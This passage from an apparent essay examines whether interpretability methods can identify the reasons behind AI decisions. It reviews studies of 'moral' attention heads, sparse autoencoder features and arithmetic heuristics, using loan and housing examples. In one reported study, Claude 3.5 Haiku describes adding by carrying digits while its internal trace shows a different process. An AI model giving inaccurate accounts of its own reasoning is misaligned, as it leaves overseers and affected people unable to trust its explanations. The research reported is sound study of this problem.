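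*Justifiability and AI* raises a similar question with the case of a hospital that adopts a policy of treating the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may still be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so the hospital has to find out what is causing them. Part of the answer is how ill the patients really are, which lies outside any model, but a mechanistic account could show which signs of illness the model responds to.

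### Outcomes and procedures as reasons to require explanations

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes should often want explanations, because a model's accuracy differs from the accuracy of the decisions people make with its help. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they mostly stuck to their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those who had a system with 85% accuracy put in less effort and did worse than those who had one with 75% accuracy.

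Explanations are less certain to solve this problem. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual kinds, such as scores for how much each input mattered, have made little or no difference in experiments. Explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check have done better. In a study of people solving reasoning puzzles with a chatbot, those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its answers got worse. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better decisions than the alternatives, the outcome-based argument gives no reason to reject it.

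His other outcome-based argument is that explanations help people correct mistakes. An applicant may agree with every fact in her file and still think the bank drew the wrong conclusion, but she can't dispute its reasoning without knowing what it was. Developers also need to know why a system went wrong to fix it. Buijsman thinks mechanistic methods are promising because they can identify the part of a network responsible for an error, although changing that part may have side effects that are hard to predict.

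The procedural arguments would apply even if explanations made no difference to outcomes. Buijsman draws on Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to plan around the rules and hold someone to account for unfair treatment. He also discusses Seth Lazar's view that people who use AI systems to exercise power over others must give them explanations for that power to be legitimate. A bank could meet part of this demand by publishing its network's aims, error rates and known biases. People could then object to the policy of using the network, but Buijsman points out that this information would not help them much in challenging a single decision.

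He thinks high-stakes decisions can still involve opaque systems, as long as someone can explain the final decision. He therefore recommends keeping the system's output separate from that decision. One health insurer uses a model to pay straightforward claims automatically. An employee assesses the rest without the model's help, so she can give her own reasons for rejecting a claim.

If a bank copied this arrangement, its network would approve some applicants automatically and send the others to a loan officer who never saw their scores. This would be an improvement, because anyone the bank refused could ask the officer for reasons and dispute them. But if the second bank did this without removing the ethnicity feature, the woman would go to the loan officer, who might refuse her because of her three missed payments and honestly say so. An applicant of another ethnicity with the same record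 would score +0.1 and get the loan without anyone reading his file. The officer's reasons could be sincere and sound, but the bank would still have treated the woman unfairly when its network sent her file to the officer.

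## Whether labelled features are considerations the model acts on

The woman's complaint against the second bank depends on the label "ethnicity", which engineers gave to a feature that lowered her score by 1.3. If the feature responded instead to postcodes where many borrowers default, she would have a different complaint. Moral labels need even more care because they sound so much like reasons. Suppose a housing association asks a language model whether it may cut off the heating of a tenant who owes rent, and the model answers that this would be unacceptable. Engineers find an active feature labelled "harm to others", and when they suppress it, the answer changes to "acceptable". This doesn't establish that the model objected because the tenant would come to harm.

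### Four claims in one label

The label runs together four claims:

1. The feature is active when a text describes harm to others.
2. It responds to the harm, and not to something that usually comes with harm.
3. It changes the model's output.
4. It changes the output because it stands for harm to others.

Engineers can test whether the feature is active on harm by running the model on texts that describe harm and texts that don't, and comparing the activations. The usual way of labelling features is an informal version of this test.

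To check that a feature represents harm and not something that merely accompanies it, researchers need texts that separate the two. Descriptions of harm usually contain unpleasant words, for example. "She sawed through his breastbone" sounds violent even if she is a surgeon saving his life, while "he put the ladder away and went home" sounds mild even if a roofer was still on the roof in the frost. A feature for harm should be active on the story about the roofer and not on the one about the surgeon.

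Engineers show that a feature changes the output by removing it or replacing its value with the one it has on another text. They also have to do the same to randomly chosen parts of the model for comparison, since damage almost anywhere might change an answer.

It is much harder to show that the feature changes the output because it represents harm. In the loan network that rescaled its activations, the missed-payments feature caused the refusal, but any equally active feature would have caused it too. The "harm to others" feature might likewise only make the model more likely to say "unacceptable". Engineers should therefore change what the internal state represents and check whether the model's answers change to match. For example, they could patch in the state from a text in which the landlord is the one without heating. If the state represents who suffers, the model should then give different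 answers about who deserves an apology and who needs to borrow a heater. If only the verdict changes, the feature should probably be labelled "disapproval". Even a feature that passed this test would meet only some of the conditions for being a motivating reason, which also requires something that functions as a goal.

### How to test a moral label

A language model might continue "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong", and researchers can find the parts of the model that push it towards either word. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) point out in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that this prompt is about a moral matter, requires a judgement of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A part that changes the answer could be responding to any of these properties, and testing more prompts that share all three would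 not show which.

Liga and colleagues studied 14 models whose weights are public, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These were seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In each one, they first picked the ten attention heads (individual attention components) whose effects were most clearly larger on moral prompts than on neutral ones.

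They then wrote new pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differ by a word or so, and one is better than the other. In a moral pair, someone mocks a crying child instead of comforting one. In other pairs, the worse phrase breaks a different kind of norm. Someone forgets a tent before a camping trip instead of inspecting it, avoids the host of a party instead of greeting her, or trusts a surprising statistic instead of verifying it. The last group is purely descriptive, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after drought. If a head responds to moral content, it should matter more for the crying child than for the tent.

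This comparison is valid only if people agree that the tent is not a moral matter. Five annotators, who did not know which group a pair belonged to, rated how much each pair concerned morality and each of the other standards. Liga and colleagues dropped 15 of the 242 rated pairs because a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. Of the remaining 227, 80 were moral, 107 involved another norm and 40 were descriptive. The average moral rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

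Every pair appeared with "morally" at the end and without it, so that Liga and colleagues could separate the effect of the word from the effect of the content. They scored each answer by adding up the probabilities the model gave to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the worse phrase while copying in that head's output from the better one, and recorded how far the score moved. They then converted the effects into shares:

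share of a head = size of its effect ÷ total size of all the heads' effects

Converting effects to shares of the total is necessary because nearly every head has larger effects on moral prompts than on neutral ones. In one of the smallest models, comparing raw effects would have identified 442 of the 512 heads as moral. Suppose a head moves the score by 0.04 on a moral pair, where all the effects add up to 0.40, and by 0.02 on a neutral pair, where they add up to 0.20. Its effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but its share of the total is 10% on both.

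Testing the heads on new pairs also guards against overestimating their specialisation, because a head that stands out on one set of prompts does so partly by chance. Liga and colleagues selected new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on moral pairs as on the others. The heads chosen on the other pairs had a share 1.01 times as large on those pairs as on moral ones. Choosing heads for their moral effects therefore produced hardly any more specialisation than choosing them for their effects on other norms.

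### The same heads for morals and manners

The ten original heads had about the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as too small a difference to matter, and the uncertainty around both figures also falls within this range. Without the word "morally", the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they do not simply detect that word.

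So "moral" is the wrong label for these heads, and "judgement of conduct" is doubtful too. A further test used pairs in which something good or bad happened to a person but nobody's conduct was in question, as when someone wins or loses a village raffle. Language models, not people, checked these pairs. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on them as on pairs about norms. Adding the word put their share halfway between those for norms and for things like harvests. The heads seem to be part of some general machinery for telling good from bad, with a modestly larger role in matters that involve people.

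The evidence that the heads change the output is better. When Liga and colleagues removed them, the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by a median of 23%, and their preference in pairs about other norms fell by 28%. They then used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing test of moral judgement, such as someone smothering a baby or someone teaching a dog to shake hands. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the scores of acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. This check was important because Liga and colleagues had written all the earlier phrases themselves.

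When models instead had to choose between two phrases marked "Option A" and "Option B", removing the heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only about half of the models. The heads may do more to put a judgement into approving or disapproving words than to make it. If so, they might matter less when a model acts than when it comments on an action. Liga and colleagues say they cannot yet tell exactly what the heads compute, so it is still unclear what the heads represent.

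### Features that respond to a word

Liga and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate moral from neutral prompts. One autoencoder, trained on a model with a billion parameters, had 91 of them. These features were far more active on the moral prompts, which all ended in "morally", than on the neutral ones, which ended in words like "typically". "Moral content" would have been a natural label for them, but the endings could also have explained the difference, so Liga and colleagues swapped the endings and measured the features' average activation again.

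| Content of the prompt | Ends in "morally" | Ends in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Changing the content from moral to neutral lowered the features' activation by about a third, but changing the last word lowered it by about 95%. This pattern held in all 14 autoencoders tested. A phrase about a rainy season's harvest that ended in "is morally" activated the features almost as much as a moral phrase did. When "Morally speaking" came at the start of the sentence instead, the features were hardly more active than with no moral word.

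A smaller group of features did separate moral pairs from pairs about other norms. But any two groups of phrases differ in something, so Liga and colleagues estimated how many such features to expect by counting those that separate some of the other norms from the rest, for instance prudence and etiquette from aesthetics and evidence. More features than this separated the moral pairs in 12 of the 14 autoencoders when the prompt included "morally", but in only 3 when it didn't.

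These results are better evidence about the autoencoders than about the models. The autoencoders reconstructed each prompt's activations fairly well but captured very little of the difference between the better and worse versions in each pair. A model could therefore represent moral content well even if the autoencoders missed it. Engineers who used such an autoencoder to explain a verdict would have a list of features that omits most of the difference between mocking a child and comforting one.

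### Whether the model represents the moral category

The models represent which kind of norm is involved. When Liga and colleagues asked them to complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of", the models preferred the annotators' answer for 81 to 92% of the prompts, where guessing among the five standards would give 20%. In the eight smaller models, the researchers also used a tool that estimates which words a model is about to produce, and found a direction for moral words even in prompts that did not ask about morality. Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the models' preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. It weakened other preferences less, or not at all.

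This direction comes closer than the heads to satisfying all four claims. It is specific to morality, it affects the verdict, and replacing it with the direction for another standard changes the content. But its effect is small, and a weaker verdict is only slight evidence that the model treats the matter as prudential instead of moral.

The most direct test of a label like "harm to others" used pairs of descriptions that Liga and colleagues call twins. Both describe the same carelessness, but in only one does somebody else bear the consequences. For example, a driver sets off without fastening her child's seatbelt in one version and her own in the other. In several of the Llama models, a few hundred neurons had seemed to matter specifically for moral pairs. When Liga and colleagues removed these neurons and tested the models on the twins, the preference weakened by about the same amount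 whoever was at risk. The neurons apparently responded to the dangerous situation, so "harm" would be a better label than "harm to others".

The models' answers depended on who was at risk. They judged the version about other people more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. A simple classifier could also identify that version from the models' internal states 90% of the time. Something inside the models therefore distinguishes harm to others from harm to oneself and probably affects the verdict, but it isn't the set of neurons an engineer would have labelled.

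### A small share and a small role

Morality may substantially affect what the models say even if removing the moral direction weakens a moral verdict by only a few per cent. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about neuron descriptions in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They ran 54 moral prompts through a Llama model, using a platform that lists the active neurons with descriptions written by AI. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions that mentioned ethics. They point out that this small share does not show that ethics plays a small role, because medical, legal or numerical representations might carry what matters morally in cases of those kinds.

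This seems right, and it applies to people too. A good neighbour who worries about the tenant's heating thinks about the frost and the baby's asthma. Those are her reasons, though she may never classify them as moral. To find out whether a model acts on moral considerations, engineers should therefore look for features that represent facts like the baby's asthma and test whether those features change the verdict. Liga and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The ten heads draw on the words that differ between the two versions of a pair, such as "mocking" and "comforting", and these words express the morally important facts whether or not the model classifies them as moral.

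The rest of the audit is weaker evidence, as Dasdan and colleagues largely acknowledge. They made no interventions, so they cannot say whether any neuron affected an answer, and they had no matched prompts on non-moral subjects. In 31 variations on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, ethics labels were about four times as common among the ten most active neurons as in the whole list. Relabelling a single neuron reduces this to about twice as common. The platform also records each neuron's highest activation over the prompt and the model's reply together, so a neuron might make the list because the model used the word "ethical" in its answer. Liga and colleagues guarded against this mistake by changing the final word. Their controls would probably change the 5% figure, but the warning doesn't depend on it.

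### Rules, consequences and moral foundations

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) looked for a model's representation of different styles of moral reasoning. The prompts asked whether an action was acceptable "given the social rule that..." or "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Each style had equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one direction tracked the style of the question and another tracked the verdict, and the two were almost unrelated. Separating style from verdict is a useful control, because a direction that seemed to represent rules might otherwise have represented strictness.

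It doesn't separate the style of reasoning from the wording of the question, though. On questions like those in the training set, a classifier that used the model's activations always identified the style correctly, but so did classifiers that only counted words. Shi then wrote 32 questions in new wording. The activation classifier got 19 right, when guessing would get 16, and a hand-made list of keywords got 24. Activations from prompts that favoured neither style showed no connection with the style the model reasoned in. Shi concludes only that the model is sensitive to the style of a question, not that it has adopted a moral theory.

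Adding the direction to the model's activations had more than twice the effect on its verdicts that adding a random direction had. But pushing the activations one way along it made the model more approving across both styles of question and both kinds of action, so some of the effect may be unrelated to style. When Shi removed the two directions, there was little selective effect on the verdicts. Removal tests whether a model normally uses something, and someone asking for the reasons behind a particular answer wants to know what the model used.

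*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the study most likely to pass Liga and colleagues' controls, because it already includes one of them. It uses a psychological theory that divides morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues found a direction for each foundation in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared breaches of each foundation with breaches of social convention written in the same format, so a direction for care should not simply represent wrongdoing of any kind.

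In all seven models that had not yet had instruction training, the direction for each of the five foundations also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation from comparison posts, though sometimes only slightly. Some sparse autoencoder features seemed to divide the foundations further, for example splitting care into physical suffering and emotional distress.

The directions may still follow topics instead of standards. Scenarios about care are full of people in pain, and scenarios about bad manners mostly aren't. Twins like the one about the seatbelts would show whether the direction for care responds to a duty to others or to pain in general. (Liga and colleagues regard the two studies as compatible, since theirs also found moral content in directions and not in dedicated heads.)

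Yu and colleagues pushed the models along these directions and recorded their answers to a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved in proportion to the push. The pushes also changed what the models said about political ideology and personal values, in ways that match correlations psychologists find in people. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared underlying structure. It could also mean that a direction labelled "loyalty" represents a broad outlook, perhaps that of a typical conservative. A model pushed towards this outlook would agree with more statements about loyalty without treating loyalty as a consideration in any decision.

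### When two accounts fit equally well

Better controls can eliminate wrong labels, but they may leave more than one account that fits. Suppose a bank sends an application to a senior officer if exactly one of two credit agencies reports missed payments. One procedure checks whether at least one agency reports them, then checks that they don't both report them. Another checks whether only the first agency reports them and whether only the second does, and sends the application on if either is true. The two procedures always lead to the same decision.

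Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the logical function XOR. The network was small enough for them to search every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. For each circuit, there were on average about 536 consistent ways to interpret its units as steps in a logical procedure, or some 45,500 accounts altogether.

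They then worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and looking for places in the network where each step might happen. To test a match, they changed a step in the procedure, made the corresponding change inside the network, and checked whether both still produced the same output. This is close to the test for whether a state affects the output because of what it stands for. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each procedure.

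The figure of 45,500 accounts overstates the problem. A circuit counts if it can reproduce the network's behaviour by itself, even if the whole network relies on something else. Many of the circuits must also overlap, because the network has only six hidden units. The 159 matches are a bigger problem because they passed intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, which would require an account to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify anything it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest account would be enough.

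Nobody has counted the possible accounts of a large language model. In these small networks, the number of interpretations grew with size, from a median of 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, which is slightly encouraging because language models learn many. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in bigger models must show why.

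If two accounts fit equally well, it may not matter which is right, because they compete as accounts of reasons only if they cite different considerations. Under either procedure, the applicant can be told that her file went to the senior officer because one agency reported missed payments and the other didn't. Two loan officers who checked the reports in different orders would give her the same reason.

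In the heating case, two accounts might fit the same evidence, one holding that the model's internal state represents harm to the tenant and the other that it represents the tenant's distress. Engineers should then look for a case that separates them, such as a tenant with dementia who would be dangerously cold without minding. If the state is active and the model still objects, that is evidence against the distress account.

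Sometimes no case or intervention will distinguish between the accounts. A follower of Dennett can accept this, as he can with the two readings of the nurse's short address history. A follower of Davidson will find it harder to accept, because on his view one of the two contents should have been the cause. He could appeal to the model's training, if the model learned to produce the state from descriptions of harm, or he could admit that the state's content is indefinite.

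Méloux and colleagues mention a more practical response, which is that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That may satisfy an engineer, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to dispute a decision, because "the tenant would be harmed" and "the tenant would be upset" need different replies. Whoever explains the decision could at least state only what the surviving accounts have in common, for instance that the model objected because of some effect on the tenant.

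### Whether interpretability has delivered

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that more than a decade of interpretability research has produced regular excitement but almost no lasting results. Several of its examples are failures of labels. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but when they used a different set of sentences, they found a different pattern instead. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

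The essay also argues that any short explanation of an advanced model must leave out many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a useful explanation has to fit into about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

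The recommended approach faces the same difficulties with labels. Shi and Yu and colleagues describe directions that are patterns across many neurons, and Shi's directions did worse than a list of keywords on new questions. Studying larger patterns may make it easier to control a model, but an engineer who labels a pattern "rule-based reasoning" still has to show that it isn't a response to the word "rule".

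Defenders of mechanistic research can reply that the essay judged it too early. The essay appeared in May 2025, a month after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Liga and colleagues have since obtained a result of the kind the essay found missing. They specified their main tests in advance, found the same pattern in all 14 models, and confirmed the heads' importance on sentences written by other people. Their study also shows that mechanistic methods can reveal when a label is false, which saliency maps alone could not do.

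The critics could fairly answer that much of this result is negative, since it shows that the "moral" heads are not specifically moral and that most of the "moral" features detect a particular word. The heads account for about a quarter of the preference on short phrases, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. These findings would not yet allow the housing association to tell its tenant what the model had objected to.

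The argument from compression is weaker as an objection to finding reasons. Nobody can compress a loan officer's brain into a paragraph, but "you missed three payments" may still be the reason she refused someone. A reason only has to identify what counted in one decision, not predict all the others. This assumes that a few considerations did count, but the essay's own example is a driver who can't explain why she chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many slight influences contributed for her to name any.

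## Decisions made by many weak heuristics

A driver may have no reason for choosing a particular parking space, or she may have dozens of slight ones. Researchers have found similar computations in language models, where many simple rules, which they call heuristics, each push the output a little in one direction and none dominates. Each heuristic is only sometimes right. The best evidence comes from arithmetic, where the right answer is undisputed.

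### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested whether language models do arithmetic by a general method, like the column method children learn, or by remembering answers. They gave four models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They then replaced each component's activation with its activation on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. The components with large effects formed a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

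About 200 of the circuit's neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to get the arithmetic right. One was very active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range slightly more likely to be the answer. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the two numbers were identical. The subtraction 226 − 68 fits several of these patterns, and their small effects add up to favour 158.

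A program compared the sums that most activated each neuron with a list of patterns and found a match for 91% of the 3,200 neurons most important to each operation. When Nikankin and colleagues removed every neuron that followed one pattern, accuracy on the sums that fit this pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The models still got most of these sums right, partly because other heuristics pushed towards the same answer. Removing neurons from several relevant heuristics at once did much more damage. In one model, removing 25 neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

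Errors didn't have a single cause either. The sums that one model got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons, on average, than those it got right, which suggests that it didn't fail for lack of applicable heuristics. But the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the sums it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose the patterns themselves, so the model's own divisions might differ. They also studied only models that read a number like 226 as a single unit. A model that reads one digit at a time might use something closer to the column method.

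### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. On one path, features for rough size combine something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. On the other, features for last digits combine a 6 and a 9 to get a sum that ends in 5. Neither path alone could have produced the model's answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

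The last-digit features were also active in some surprising places, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with features for "9 plus 9", the model gave the year as 1998. This is good evidence that the features add last digits, since the answer changed as their labels predict.

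The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method, saying that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes, so the model's answer does not count because it is inaccurate.

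The schoolbook method still proves that 95 is correct, so someone who only wants to justify the answer loses nothing by getting the wrong account of how the model reached it. A bank has no similar proof that an applicant will default.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as equations, computer code and stories. Many of the same heuristic neurons did the work in all three formats. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format and failed it in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run then corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. (This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the copied activations came from a run that had already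 reached the right answer.)

The labels varied more across formats than the neurons did. In the largest model, only 31% of the shared neurons received exactly the same classification in all three formats, though the classifications overlapped a good deal. An engineer who labelled a neuron by studying equations might therefore misdescribe its role in a story problem.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more orderly account. They studied three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had used, and found that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix. It combines a straight line that represents a number's size with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle for 10 works like a clock with ten hours. If the hand starts at 6 and moves forward nine hours, it stops at 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. Kantamneni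 and Tegmark argue that the models add by making rotations like this one. When they replaced the inputs to one model's most important neurons with values calculated from this account, the neurons performed about 75% as well as with their real inputs. They could not find the exact step that combines the two numbers, and they accept that the method may be one of several that the models use together.

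The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron for "the sum ends in 5" could be responding to one position on the ten-hour dial, in which case some of the heuristics are parts of a single procedure. Something similar may be true of the Othello network that represented the tiles on the board, since later work cited by Nikankin and colleagues found that it relies on many heuristics. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as a "motley mix" of principled circuits and shortcuts that operate at the same time. This fits the evidence on arithmetic better than circuits or shortcuts alone. It also means that a computation with no dominant neuron may still have a dominant step at a higher level.

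### Eighty small factors

Suppose the bank in the hypothetical loan case installs a new network in which eighty features each affect the applicant's score by the same amount.

| Features | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 adverse | −0.03 | −1.8 |
| 20 favourable | +0.03 | +0.6 |
| All 80 | | −1.2 |

The score is −1.2, as before, and the bank refuses the loan. If engineers remove any one adverse feature, the score rises to −1.17 and the decision stays the same. Removing 40 brings the score to exactly 0, which still means refusal, so they have to remove 41 to get an approval.

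If the bank has to name the four main factors against the applicant, sixty factors tie for the largest, so it could write 487,635 equally accurate letters, each naming a different four. Any four contribute −0.12, a tenth of the score. If the applicant corrected all four, she would score −1.08 and the bank would refuse her again. Taylor explains an event by finding something without which it would not have happened. Here, any 41 of the sixty features together meet that condition, but no single feature does.

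The refusal could have had several reasons even if none was the main one. Suppose someone stays home from a party because it is raining, the party is far away, she slept badly and she has an early meeting. None of these would have kept her home by itself, but they were all reasons she stayed. Her case is easy because she can say what each reason was. If nobody can tell what the sixty features respond to, as with the 200 tiny ones in the bank's first network, the bank has no reasons it could give the applicant, even if it has a complete list of causes.

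Alternatively, the reason might be the whole sum. The bank could then send the applicant all eighty lines, which would be the most accurate explanation and short enough for a patient person to read. (She could not read 3,200 lines, the number of important neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied for each operation.) But accuracy is not enough. Suppose the applicant moved to a new city last year, and so has a new address, job, phone number and bank branch. If 45 of the sixty adverse features respond to changes like these, the list will look like 45 separate complaints, when they all come from her move. She would learn more from one sentence saying that her move counted against her.

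### When a pattern is more than a summary

That sentence suggests that the reason may instead be a pattern that the small features track together. The 45 features contribute −1.35, and without them the score would be +0.15. The move therefore seems to have decided the outcome, although no single feature did. Williams and colleagues defend explanations of this kind, arguing that higher-level mechanisms are no less real than lower-level ones and that researchers should judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

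The danger is that someone can nearly always find a phrase that roughly covers 45 small features. Removing the 45 features filed under "moved last year" makes the network approve the loan, but so would removing any other 45 adverse features, so this test doesn't show that the phrase is right. Engineers need to change the date of the move in her application, along with whatever would normally change with it, and check whether these features respond while the others stay the same. They should also write down what the pattern predicts for new applicants before running the network, and include people for whom a rival pattern, such as "changed jobs last year", predicts something different.

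*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests. The researchers asked models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. A model could convert both to the same unit, or it could use two crude cues, the larger number and the larger unit. In this example, the cues disagree. The researchers fitted several accounts of this kind to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 new ones.

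For one model comparing metric lengths, the two crude cues explained 76% of the variation in its preferences when the lengths were close, while the true difference in length explained only 2%. Part of this gap arises because the true difference barely varies among close comparisons. But an account that used the exact sizes of the differences in number and unit explained only 6%, so the model seems to respond to the crude cues. The crude-cue account also predicts the model's mistakes, which counts in its favor, because someone who only wanted to make the model look sensible would not have chosen it.

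Sasaki and colleagues then found internal states that represented the two differences and replaced them with states from other comparisons. The model's answers changed as predicted more often than in the same test of three rival accounts. The bank could also copy a control from Kantamneni and Tegmark, who fitted a helix to the numbers in scrambled order and found that it had no causal role in the model's answers. A causal role would have shown that the helix was flexible enough to fit anything.

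A pattern that predicts the network's decisions well may come from the applicants rather than from the network. Suppose one internal state represents that the applicant has moved, and this state activates the 45 features. Then the decision had a dominant step after all, and engineers can suppress that state and see all 45 features become inactive. But the network might have no such state, and the features might be active together only because people who move usually change their job, phone number and bank as well. Someone who moved but kept all of these would then get a good score, so moving can't itself be what lowers the score. A follower of Dennett could still say that the network counts moving against applicants, as long as this predicts most of its decisions, but a follower of Davidson would need the internal state to say so.

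Lindsey and colleagues describe two medical examples that differ in roughly this way. In one, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests asking whether she has vision problems. Features for her pregnancy and symptoms fed into features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about her appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. Here, many inputs activated one internal state, and a doctor would recognise what that state represents as a reason to ask about her vision.

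In the other example, a man is tired and short of breath and has swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. This is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a possible heart attack. But the graph was more complex, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses. They say the model generally seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. A doctor could justify the question about chest pain, but there isn't enough evidence to say that the model suggested it for the doctor's reason.

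### Trusting the sum

The bank might have a reason even if its network does not. Suppose it tested the network on old loans and found that 700 of every 1,000 borrowers with scores near −1.2 had failed to repay. It could then say that it refused the applicant because it trusts the total. Similarly, when a committee rejects a proposal by sixty votes to twenty, no single vote is decisive, and the committee's reason is that most members opposed the proposal. Trusting the total is a respectable reason, and the bank could give it even if nobody knew what any of the eighty features stood for.

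But it leaves the applicant little to dispute except the bank's statistics, and those may not hold for people like her. Heuristics can work well on ordinary cases and fail on others, as happens when language models do addition. The models write a number from left to right, so they have to choose the first digit before they have dealt with the digits to its right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that they look just one digit ahead to see whether anything will carry over. This usually works for two numbers, but in 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so whether the answer begins with 3 or 4 depends on the ones, which the heuristic ignores. With more than two numbers, carrying is more complicated and the heuristic fails. A test that used only pairs of numbers would have made these models look fairly reliable.

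*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* concludes that even broad success does not show whether a model relies on sound principles or many shortcuts. If very few of the old loans went to people who move as often as the nurse, the figure of 700 in 1,000 is weak evidence about her. The bank could learn of this problem from a mechanistic account showing that most of the features that count against her respond to moving.

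### Hiring panels and clinical impressions

People also make decisions in which no single factor dominates. A hiring panel may prefer one candidate to another because of twenty small differences, then tell the rejected candidate that he lacked experience managing a budget. A doctor may order tests because a patient "just looks ill". If a colleague asks why, she might mention his colour and his short answers. In both cases, people give some reasons, but it's not obvious that they acted on those reasons.

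*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a person can accurately describe what she considered and still be wrong about why she reached her conclusion. The doctor may have noticed the patient's colour, but the way he was holding his side might have led her to order the tests without it. The panel could check its letter by imagining the same candidate with experience of managing a budget. If he would still have lost, the letter, though everything in it is true, is as misleading as the bank's list of four factors.

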